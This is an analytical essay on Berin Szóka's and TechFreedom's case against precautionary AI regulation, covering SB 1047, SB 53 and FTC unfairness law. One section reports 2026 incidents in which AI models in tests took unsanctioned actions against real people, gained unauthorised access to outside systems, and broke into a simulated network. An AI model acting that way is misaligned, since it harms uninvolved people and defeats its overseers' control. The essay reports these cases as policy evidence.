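# Berin Szóka's case against precautionary AI safety regulation

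## Szóka, TechFreedom and the idea of permissionless innovation

Berin Szóka is a lawyer and the president of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C., that he founded in 2010. Most of his work concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks. He also works on online speech law. He is among those who distrust precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence, meaning rules that hold a technology back until its makers have shown it to be safe enough. They would rather have courts and agencies apply existing law to harms as they appear.

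Libertarians often call their preferred policy "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who worked with Szóka in the late 2000s, did much to popularize the phrase. Szóka shares many of Thierer's premises, but his argument focuses more on law and institutions, especially how much discretion an agency should have.

### Career and organisation

Szóka studied economics at Duke University and law at the University of Virginia, clerked for a federal judge in Oklahoma and practised communications law at Latham & Watkins, according to Cato Unbound's *Berin Szóka*. He then joined the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank, where he was a senior fellow and directed the Center for Internet Freedom, according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*. The foundation closed during the financial downturn. In a 2019 interview with InsideSources, Szóka said he started TechFreedom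 to continue its work and add subjects it had neglected, such as civil liberties and surveillance.

TechFreedom launched with a free book, *The Next Digital Decade*, edited by Szóka and Adam Marcus. By TechFreedom's count, it contained 31 essays by 26 authors. VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, supported the project financially. InfluenceWatch, citing the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets, reports that TechFreedom has deep ties to Google and Facebook. Those ties are relevant because TechFreedom argues against regulating technology firms, though they do not determine whether its arguments are sound.

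Szóka told InsideSources that TechFreedom is closer to a public interest law firm than to an advocacy group, and that its general theme is "not giving too much discretion to regulators". He said he was amazed by people who propose broad powers for an agency without asking how their opponents would use them. On net neutrality (rules against broadband providers favouring some traffic), he likewise said that TechFreedom had always objected to the FCC's authority over internet services, not to the neutrality principles. He defended Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, by arguing that sites have too many comments to vet each one carefully. This put him at odds with Republicans who wanted to punish platforms for alleged bias, and he called an April 2018 House hearing on the subject "the last straw".

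Szóka's most sustained work has been on the FTC, which he and the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne nicknamed the "Federal Technology Commission" in 2013. In *FTC Stakeholder Perspectives*, Szóka and Owens (2017) accepted that the agency would keep playing that role and argued that the open questions concerned its procedures, standards of proof and institutional structure.

### Two defaults and the burden of proof

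Permissionless innovation is a policy default that lets people build and sell new technology without prior approval, subject to legal intervention when someone shows harm. The precautionary principle is a default that lets government restrict a technology with uncertain but serious risks until its makers show that it is safe enough.

Thierer gave his own definition of permissionless innovation in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk published on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog to which Szóka also contributed. He held that people should normally be free to try out new technologies and ways of doing business, except where there is a "compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. He argued that innovation is the most important single cause of long-run human well-being and that people learn by trial and error. He concluded that restrictions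 should be a last resort and should respond to evidence of concrete harm, not worst-case hypotheticals. Where government must act, he preferred ex post rules, which it enforces after conduct or harm has occurred, to ex ante rules, which apply before a product is released.

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds only that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. A well-known sentence from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Taken alone, that sentence does not require an innovator to prove anything. Under the strong version, a product stays off the market until its maker has demonstrated that it is safe.

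| Default | Who carries the burden | While the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | Whoever wants a restriction | The product may go on sale |
| Weak precaution | The regulator, who must point to a credible threat but need not prove the causal chain | The regulator may act |
| Strong precaution | The innovator, who must show safety | The product stays off the market |

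The precautionary and permissionless defaults tend to agree when the evidence is conclusive, since nobody defends selling a proven poison or banning a product that everyone knows is harmless. They disagree when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with a new technology.

Thierer allows exceptions to his default. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he reserved the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons met that test and that some police profiling algorithms might, while the vast majority of AI applications did not. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he gave nearly the same list but joined it with "and". An interview is an imprecise source for a legal test, but the choice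 of conjunction determines how wide the exception is. With "or", a catastrophic and irreversible harm could qualify even if nobody can say how likely it is. With "and", it could not, which matters for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) because people dispute its probability.

### Where the ideas came from

Nobody has firmly established who first used the phrase "permissionless innovation". Thierer disclaimed credit and pointed to a remark by Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, reported being told that Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, had coined it with private rather than government obstacles in mind. On that account,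 the term first described an open network on which anyone could launch a service without asking the operator, and policy writers later applied it to government. Manne credited Thierer with developing the concept best.

Thierer and Szóka (2009) set out their political philosophy, which they called cyber-libertarianism, in an outline they hoped to expand into a book. They wrote that Internet freedom is "freedom from state action" and that liberty of contract, innovation and exchange is inseparable from liberty of speech. For "code failures", their term for failures in online markets, they expected voluntary and commercial remedies to work better than government ones, chiefly because government is slower. They called privacy "a subjective condition", preferred user tools and industry self-regulation to privacy law, and dismissed open-access rules for networks as infrastructure socialism. That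 dismissal is in tension with Szóka's later statement that TechFreedom never objected to net neutrality's principles, although the outline predates TechFreedom and had two authors.

The terms "permissionless innovation" and "precautionary principle" do not appear in the 2009 essay, nor does any rule about the burden of proof. Its case rests on individual liberty and the speed of markets, and the liberty argument has force only for readers who already think state coercion especially objectionable.

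A more direct source of the later theory is Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel divided political attitudes into stasis, the desire for a regulated and engineered world, and dynamism, which accepts an unpredictable future and treats mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Szóka told InsideSources that the book had always been his "lodestar". In *The Case for Internet Optimism, Part 1*, a chapter of *The Next Digital Decade*, Thierer (2010) used Postrel's division to sort writers about the internet into camps.

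Thierer then developed the idea on his own. He spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before moving to the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. Its biography of him (R Street Institute (2026)) describes his whole policy vision as rooted in permissionless innovation. He wrote the book of that title, proposed the idea as the default for all technologies, and applied it to AI in the 2022 essay.

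Szóka's vocabulary differs from Thierer's. His testimony and filings discuss harm and benefit, trade-offs, fair notice and the limits of agency power. In the 2017 testimony, "precautionary principle" appears in a footnote, in a quotation from a privacy law handbook whose authors observe that American law mostly does not apply one. Calling Szóka an advocate of permissionless innovation therefore describes his position in Thierer's terms, though the description fits reasonably well. In a footnote to their 2025 filing, *Request for Information on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects*, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung include TechFreedom's mission statement, which commits the organization to policy that "makes experimentation, entrepreneurship, and investment possible". This is close to Thierer's definition of permissionless innovation, although it does not use the phrase.

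### The 2012 dispute over privacy harm

Szóka's approach was already visible in an argument about personal data. In early 2012 the White House and the FTC each published a report on consumer privacy. In its report, the FTC said the range of recognised privacy harms should be "more expansive than economic or physical harm or unwarranted intrusions", as TechFreedom quoted it, and include harms from unanticipated uses of data. Szóka testified before a House subcommittee three days after the FTC's report came out.

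His objection started from the history of the FTC's power to punish "unfair" practices even when a company has deceived nobody. In 1964, he recounted, the agency defined unfairness in highly subjective terms, without weighing a practice's benefits, and by the 1970s it was writing rules on subjects ranging from funeral homes to children's advertising. The *Washington Post* called it the "National Nanny", and Congress briefly shut it down and cut its budget. The agency then adopted a narrower test in 1980, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In *Balancing Privacy and Innovation*, Szóka (2012) argued that the FTC had since "staked out a bolder position on the scope of harm" than many people realised.

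His main example was FrostWire, an Android file-sharing app whose default settings exposed users' files to strangers. The FTC had alleged non-monetary injuries, including loss of control over intimate photographs. In oral remarks that TechFreedom published, Szóka approved of the case as a proper use of the unfairness doctrine against a trap for users, and he accepted that unfairness can cover reputational harm. But he was troubled that FrostWire had settled, as nearly every such defendant does, so no court had ruled on the wider idea of harm. The 2017 testimony cited a study in which 1,524 of 2,092 FTC enforcement actions ended in consent decrees without adjudication. If the existing test proved too narrow, he wanted Congress to legislate for the specific harm instead of letting the agency stretch the meaning of harm.

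Szóka told the subcommittee that the unfairness doctrine "requires actual harm, not merely the risk of harm", but the statute, which his own written testimony quotes in a footnote, covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury. He may have meant to exclude only speculative risks, but the law as written does reach some harm that has not yet happened. He also warned that the doctrine at its worst would probably have banned the camera in 1890. The test he was defending would have required regulators to consider the camera's benefits, so his warning applies only to the looser version of unfairness that the FTC gave up in 1980.

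Like Thierer, Szóka was suspicious of how officials see new technology. He cited the economist Ronald Coase's remark that economists look for a monopoly explanation when they do not understand a business practice. He predicted that regulators would do the same with data, overestimating visible harms and missing unseen benefits. But he also asked Congress to make sure the FTC built up proper technical expertise, and pointed out that it had 34 percent fewer staff in 2010 than in 1980. Two years later, Thierer (2014) discussed the same field in terms of precaution in *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*.

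### The charge of caricature

Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University argue that the choice between innovation and regulation is a false one. In a white paper summarised in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they say that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as little better than Luddism, in the service of a libertarian and neoliberal agenda. Their counterexample is the draft of what became the EU's AI Act, which proposed to ban a few uses outright, such as systems that exploit vulnerable groups, but relied on transparency duties and voluntary codes of conduct for many others. Rosner and Bakir note that advocates of permissionless innovation also recommend transparency and voluntary codes.

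The charge is true of some of Thierer's writing. His 2022 essay says the precautionary principle requires creators to prove the absence of "any theoretical harms", but then cites the Wingspread sentence, which has no such requirement, as the principle's classic formulation. A reader could wrongly conclude that everyone who favours precaution favours the strong version.

Thierer himself had given the best reply five years earlier. In the 2017 talk he conceded that the precautionary principle is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest" and has many versions. He said that advocates of permissionless innovation rarely want to abolish any agency and mostly mean that innovators should have more freedom. He thought that neither side had a settled definition of technological harm, and that both were moving in practice towards "soft law" such as industry codes and negotiated best practices.

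Even without the caricature, a disagreement about proof remains. Rosner and Bakir show that lawmakers need not choose a single default for all uses of AI. A statute can apply one default to some uses and the other to the rest, as the EU draft did, but its drafters still have to decide what happens to each use while the evidence is inconclusive.

Szóka's own answer to that question for AI has to be drawn mainly from legal filings. He wrote the most substantial one, from September 2025, with two TechFreedom colleagues, Bilal Sayyed and Andy Jung. They proposed that Congress let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer protection law against AI services while displacing the states' own divergent versions, and they opposed civil penalties for novel AI practices under broad standards like unfairness. Other statements on AI come from the organisation or its staff. Jung, for example, spoke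 for TechFreedom at an FTC meeting, where he described free AI tools that write code and paint French bulldogs in the style of Rembrandt (TechFreedom, 2023). Coalition letters that TechFreedom has signed are evidence of the organisation's position, but only indirect evidence of Szóka's.

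## The objection to proving safety in advance

California's SB 1047 is a good test of the argument about proof because it would have imposed duties on AI developers before any harm occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. TechFreedom was among the organisations that signed a letter asking for the veto, which lists no individual signatories.

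### What the bill required

The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. It applied to developers of "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

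The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of "comparable severity" also counted.

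Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities. It had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

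Senate Bill 1047 did not require an agency to approve models. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) contrasted this with licensing or pre-clearance, which he called overly invasive. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation (up to $10 million for a model at the threshold) and up to 30 percent for later ones. Those penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

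Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded from this that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the bill listed injunctions separately, without that condition, so a court could in principle have stopped a dangerous release, although California law makes such orders hard to obtain.

### How far the bill was precautionary

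In June 2024, some of TechFreedom's allies objected to "the application of the precautionary principle" in the bill's limited duty exemption. The ten signatories, who included the International Center for Law & Economics and Adam Thierer but not TechFreedom, wrote that developers would have to guarantee before training began that nobody could misuse their models.

The word "guarantee" overstated what even the earlier drafts of SB 1047 required. They required "reasonable assurance", which, as Brookings pointed out, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" under the text. Amendments then removed the limited duty exemption, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In August Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI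 Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under this standard "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

He was nearly right. The developer had to investigate its own model and keep the evidence, but it also first judged whether the risk was reasonable. If the attorney general disagreed, the state would normally have had to prove its case in court. The final bill was therefore closer to weak precaution than to strong precaution.

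Two texts from August 2024 show TechFreedom's objections. The first is the veto letter, which eight organisations signed and the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) published. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates the letter to 27 August, so the signatories were writing about the amended bill. The second is *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, a Reason magazine article that TechFreedom lists among its work. The article is evidence of the organisation's view, not of Szóka's own. It describes the bill before the August amendments, and several of its criticisms were soon out of date.

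| Criticism | Where it appeared | The bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee safety before training | International Center for Law & Economics letter | Removed; the duty is reasonable care |
| Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Reason | Removed |
| Developers face yearly audits and 72-hour incident reports | Reason | Kept, with audits starting in 2026 instead of 2028 |
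| Developers answer for other people's modifications | Reason | Kept, if the original model materially enabled the harm |
| An agency can redefine which models the bill covers | NetChoice letter | Partly true; it could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar ones |
| The bill regulates development instead of misuse | NetChoice letter | Kept |

### Development or misuse

The signatories of the veto letter called the last of these the bill's "fundamental problem". They quoted eight of California's members of Congress, who thought it was unfair to ask a developer to control everything its customers do with a model. The signatories wanted legislation that holds bad actors directly responsible, on the view that a criminal is to blame for misusing a general-purpose model, as with any other general-purpose tool.

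Mowshowitz answered this argument when he wrote about the veto. He argued that people will use a capable model for whatever it can do, and that banning certain uses would do little to stop a terrorist or a hostile government, and even less to stop an AI system acting on its own. He concluded that danger is a property of the model, and that only the developer can prevent the worst outcomes without massively intruding on everyone else's affairs.

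Szóka also warned libertarians that regulating uses of AI would produce an ever-growing list of things each business must stop its AI from doing, much like the EU's AI Act. He credited Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, with seeing the same danger. The veto letter's signatories also held up Europe as a warning, but Szóka's point applies less to them than to Newsom, who wanted rules that depend on use. The signatories had asked for penalties on wrongdoers, which need not include compliance duties for every business that uses AI.

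The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Reason article argued that developers would need "superhuman foresight" to predict how strangers might alter a model, and would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits. It cited a July 2024 US Commerce Department report that advised against immediately restricting open weights.

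The final bill addressed part of this complaint. It required a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer still controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing power became a developer with duties of their own. The original developer was responsible only for harm that its model had materially enabled, and not for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

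The core of the complaint still applied to the amended bill. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. A jury might well have found that, because at the time a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball objected that broad liability waivers had been essential to open-source software, and he called the amended bill "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy". The bill's text supports him on waivers, because it voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to a model.

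The bill also had a drafting flaw. Its definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out the cheap modifications that worried people most. A court might still have applied the bill to them by finding that the original model had materially enabled the harm, but a developer could not have been sure of that.

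### Harms that had not happened

The veto letter's second premise was that the harms were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a foundation model (a large model with many uses) to cause mass casualties. That was true in August 2024. The signatories also quoted a claim from academic research that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This claim has little bearing on SB 1047, because the bill covered harms far short of extinction and a model that cannot teach itself new skills may still give an attacker useful instructions.

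Wiener had already answered a similar charge from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who had described the bill's concerns as hypothetical existential risks. He replied that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks" such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, not "Terminator" scenarios. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. He also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These were informed warnings, but Wiener had no actual disaster to cite. He and the signatories were using different tests, since a threat can be credible before it has harmed anyone. The federal statute that Szóka discussed in his 2012 privacy testimony likewise covers practices "likely to cause" injury.

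The evidence has changed since then. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions in July against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The actions caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model at the centre of the incident often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

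In September, Anthropic described other cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four tests, its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In December, the UK's AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into its hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run.

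The cyberattacks and autonomous misconduct in SB 1047's definition of critical harm can no longer fairly be called theoretical. Models have shown both the ability and the behaviour, though they have not caused damage on the scale the bill described. None of these reports contradicts the veto letter's narrower statement about mass casualties.

People discovered the behaviours in these reports by testing for them, which is an argument for requiring tests. But a government institute and a private company did this work without any rule that made developers prove safety first. SB 1047's ban on risky releases would not have stopped the tests, because it exempted use for evaluation.

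### Cost and clarity

The third premise was that compliance would be expensive and its terms unclear. The signatories' main example was "average market prices of cloud compute", the measure used to determine whether a model had cost more than $100 million. Because large customers negotiate private discounts, the signatories thought an average price would be "difficult to impossible" to establish, which would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim".

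That example was weak. The bill relied on the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company, not the agency, would have made the first estimate. A firm that had spent $98 million might have worried about the calculation, but one that had spent $20 million or $500 million would have known whether the bill covered it.

The open-ended phrase "other grave harms" of comparable severity was a better example of vagueness, as was the reasonable care standard. A developer could not know in advance what a jury would consider reasonable care, and the state's guidance was not due until 2027. Still, any negligence standard creates this kind of uncertainty, and Brookings noted that existing tort law already holds AI developers to reasonable care. Someone who prefers lawsuits after harm to rules before it therefore has to accept much of the same vagueness.

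The June letter from TechFreedom's allies made a stronger point about the threshold. Computing costs fall quickly, so a competitor might train an equally capable model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the rules. The final bill did not fix this. The dollar floor was meant to keep small companies exempt as computing became cheaper, but it would eventually exempt some equally dangerous models too.

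Neither the signatories nor Wiener estimated the cost of compliance. The signatories called compliance burdensome, while Wiener called the requirements "modest and straightforward" and noted that the largest developers had already promised the White House to do similar testing.

### When testing is worth its cost

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that testing a new model before release costs $2 billion, mostly through delay. Without testing, the model has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure, and testing catches 80 percent of such failures. Testing then reduces the expected loss by the chance of failure, times the share of failures it catches, times the cost of a failure.

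If a failure costs $50 billion, testing averts 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $0.4 billion. Testing costs $2 billion, so the critics are right in this case. If a failure costs $1 trillion, testing averts $8 billion and is well worth the money. Testing breaks even when a failure costs $250 billion.

The probability matters just as much. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, testing is worth its cost only if the chance of failure is above 0.25 percent. Two people who agree about everything else will reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. Neither can prove their estimate for a new kind of model, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model goes on sale if the state must establish the probability, but waits if the developer must. A rule like SB 1047's makes developers run tests that would narrow the range of estimates,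 a benefit the simple calculation leaves out.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The calculation also assumes that every loss is a sum of money that society can absorb before it tries again. The case for permissionless innovation depends on that assumption, because it holds that people learn from their errors and correct them. This works when people notice an error in time, survive it and can reverse it, as they usually can with a faulty app.

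Harm from an advanced model may be irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Mowshowitz said of a model escaping its developer's control, "You can't take the damage back once that happens."

Repeated releases make this problem worse. Suppose each release carries an independent 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster. After 50 releases, the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. Testing that catches 80 percent of failures lowers it to about 10 percent. Developers would learn from a reversible disaster and make later releases safer, but what they learned from an irreversible one would come too late to undo the harm.

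Thierer allows for this, since his 2022 list of exceptions includes irreversible or catastrophic harms. The objection is therefore consistent with permissionless innovation as he defined it, and the question becomes whether advanced AI belongs among the exceptions and how much evidence a legislature needs before putting it there. In July 2025 another California Assembly analysis described the difficulty as a choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting until mitigation is no longer possible.

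Defenders of the permissionless default have two good answers. One is that delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies before a new medicine arrives cannot benefit from it, and Szóka has long complained that regulators overlook such unseen benefits. The other is that if no evidence were required, a large enough imagined loss could justify any restriction, however unlikely the loss. Legislatures should therefore demand less evidence when a harm is irreversible, but they should still demand some.

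### The veto and SB 53

TechFreedom had asked for a veto of SB 1047 and got one, but mostly for other reasons. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

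Newsom wrote in his veto letter that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails" based on evidence. Szóka was closest to Newsom in his concern for innovation and his demand for empirical support. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reasons, and thought that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed.

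Exactly a year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. Wiener had expanded it using recommendations from a working group that Newsom convened. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, while developers with revenue under $500 million have lighter duties. According to a September 2025 analysis from the California Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

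The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for leaving room for experimentation while giving the state information about risks as they emerge. TechFreedom appears to have taken no public position on the law.

Andy Jung, TechFreedom's associate counsel, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Congress should decide whether to displace state AI laws. He did not mention SB 53, but he discussed a draft federal bill that would probably block it. The bill would block state rules on model development for three years but leave alone state laws on how people use AI, the same distinction the veto letter made. Jung doubted that Congress would act and thought a patchwork of state rules "seems inevitable". By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating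 the Frontier* (2026).

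## Enforcing existing law instead of licensing AI

While California was replacing SB 1047 with SB 53, Szóka co-wrote two filings on how the federal government could govern AI mostly through existing consumer protection law. The main alternative is a licensing regime, in which a developer needs a government permit to train or release a model. Szóka and his co-authors did not discuss such permits in either filing, but they proposed letting developers release products first and having enforcers step in if those products harm people.

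In March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, Andy Jung of TechFreedom wanted the plan to "state up-front that AI is already regulated" and to have agencies use their existing powers against harmful AI practices. He also wanted agencies to judge open models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other technologies already pose.

Szóka wrote the September 2025 filing with Jung and Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, in response to a federal request for examples of state laws that harm the national economy. He wrote the October filing with Jung and James Dunstan, TechFreedom's senior counsel, for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They wrote in it that they were not advocating complete deregulation.

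### A federal law that states enforce

The September proposal starts from Section 230, which protects online services from liability only for content that someone else provides. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider. A chatbot composes new text rather than showing pages that others wrote, as a search engine does. Szóka and colleagues concluded that Section 230 does not protect generative AI, so consumer protection law applies to it in full. They added that courts have rarely had to apply that law to digital services because Section 230 protected most of them.

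Every state has its own version of Section 5, the part of the FTC Act that bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. Thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to follow federal precedent. Courts in only five of the other twenty treat it as persuasive. Unlike the federal act, all the state laws let private citizens sue, and most allow damages beyond the actual loss. Szóka and his co-authors thought private suits made sense against a dry cleaner who overbills customers, but not against a nationwide service, where the trade-offs are larger.

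"A patchwork of inconsistent state consumer protection laws would stifle AI services," Szóka said in TechFreedom's *States Shouldn’t Diverge from Modern FTC Case Law, Especially on AI*. His remedy adapts a privacy bill that the Obama administration drafted in 2015. It would work as follows:

1. Congress defines a category of Section 5 violations involving AI services and lets state attorneys general sue over them in federal court.
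2. An attorney general sends the FTC the complaint and the main evidence at least 30 days before suing, and can ask for a faster review if residents face substantial harm.
3. The FTC joins the case, takes it over or lets the state proceed alone. The court gives substantial weight to the FTC's reading of the law.
4. The court can order the company to stop, but cannot impose civil penalties for a novel practice. Individuals have no right to sue.
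5. States may no longer apply their own laws to AI services, or at least to those that operate nationwide or have more than a set number of users.

Szóka and his colleagues opposed penalties because a company cannot know in advance what a court will call unfair. They pointed out that Congress had dropped a provision in 2010 that would have authorised such penalties for the FTC. They were more open to refunds and saw good reason to compensate injured consumers for their losses, provided that the same rule applied to AI as to everything else. Congress would have to authorise refunds explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not allow it to recover money for consumers.

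The last step, displacing state law, is the least precise. In some places the authors wrote of displacing state consumer protection law, and in others of displacing "the application of state laws to AI". The broader wording could include negligence and product liability, the usual grounds on which injured people win compensation. The authors did not say whether people could still bring those suits. If they could not, the proposal would remove much of the after-the-fact law that is supposed to make permissionless innovation safe.

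The filing also calls for state courts to read unfair competition statutes in line with modern federal antitrust law. It cites three appeals court decisions from the 1980s that rejected the FTC's attempts to go further.

### The unfairness test and the missing case law

Under the unfairness test that the FTC adopted in 1980, now part of Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Deception is a separate offence and easier to recognise. It is a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, thought the FTC had given some useful guidance on deceptive AI, for example by charging DoNotPay over its claim to offer a "robot lawyer", but they found only one directly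 relevant case on unfairness.

That case concerned Rytr, a writing assistant with 43 uses, one of which was generating testimonials and reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature was unfair because its only likely use was to produce fake reviews, which mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented. Holyoak objected to treating a neutral drafting tool as inherently unfair because some customers might abuse it. Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, disputed a second charge, that Rytr had supplied the means for deception. He wrote that such liability traditionally covered inherently deceptive products and misleading marketing materials, and that Rytr had supplied neither.

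Rytr settled, as has every other company in the FTC's AI consumer protection cases, so no court has decided who was right. Dunstan and his co-authors proposed that the FTC hold separate public workshops on unfair and deceptive AI, then publish a draft policy statement for comment, with concrete examples of banned conduct and the reasoning behind each. They also wanted the agency to revive closing letters, which explain why it decided not to bring a case. They called this a second-best substitute for court rulings, because a policy statement would not bind the FTC.

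Such guidance would help with practices that resemble past cases, but less with new ones, which were the main concern raised. TechFreedom had also signed the letter that called SB 1047's terms unclear. The October filing makes much the same complaint about the law Szóka prefers, comparing its undefined powers to a sword hanging over the industry.

### A chatbot that injures its users

Suppose a company offers a health chatbot to ten million people. An update makes it recommend twice the safe dose of a common painkiller, and about 40 users a month end up in hospital.

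The injury is clearly substantial. Users consulted the chatbot because they did not know the right dose, so they probably could not have avoided the injury. The company might point to a notice telling users to check with a doctor, but a notice that few people read does little to protect users from a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Whether the benefits of a practice outweigh the injuries depends on how the enforcer defines the practice. If the practice is offering a health chatbot, the benefits to ten million people may outweigh 40 injuries a month. If the practice is running the chatbot without an inexpensive check on dosage advice, there is almost no benefit to offset the injuries. The FTC took the narrower approach in Rytr when it challenged the review feature instead of the whole product.

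An attorney general would have a strong case under Szóka's statute. Hospitals would notice the pattern, the company would be easy to identify, and it could correct the fault for every user at once. About 40 more injuries would occur during the 30-day notice period unless the FTC agreed to move faster, though a company that cared about its reputation would probably fix the fault before the period ended. The people already hurt would receive nothing from the case unless Congress had authorised refunds or compensation.

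### A model misused in a mass-casualty attack

Now suppose that a terrorist group uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack with a pathogen, and 5,000 people die.

Unfairness law could apply in principle. The victims need not have been the developer's customers, because the FTC in Rytr counted harm to shoppers who had never used the service. The victims could not have avoided the injury, and a court might find that it outweighed any benefit of releasing the model without adequate safeguards.

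But Holyoak's objection is much stronger here. Rytr's feature had a narrow purpose that invited abuse, whereas millions of people would use this model for ordinary work. If her view prevailed, the law would hold only the attackers liable, not the developer, which could have prevented the attack at the lowest cost. The attackers might be dead or abroad, and would have ignored the threat of a lawsuit anyway.

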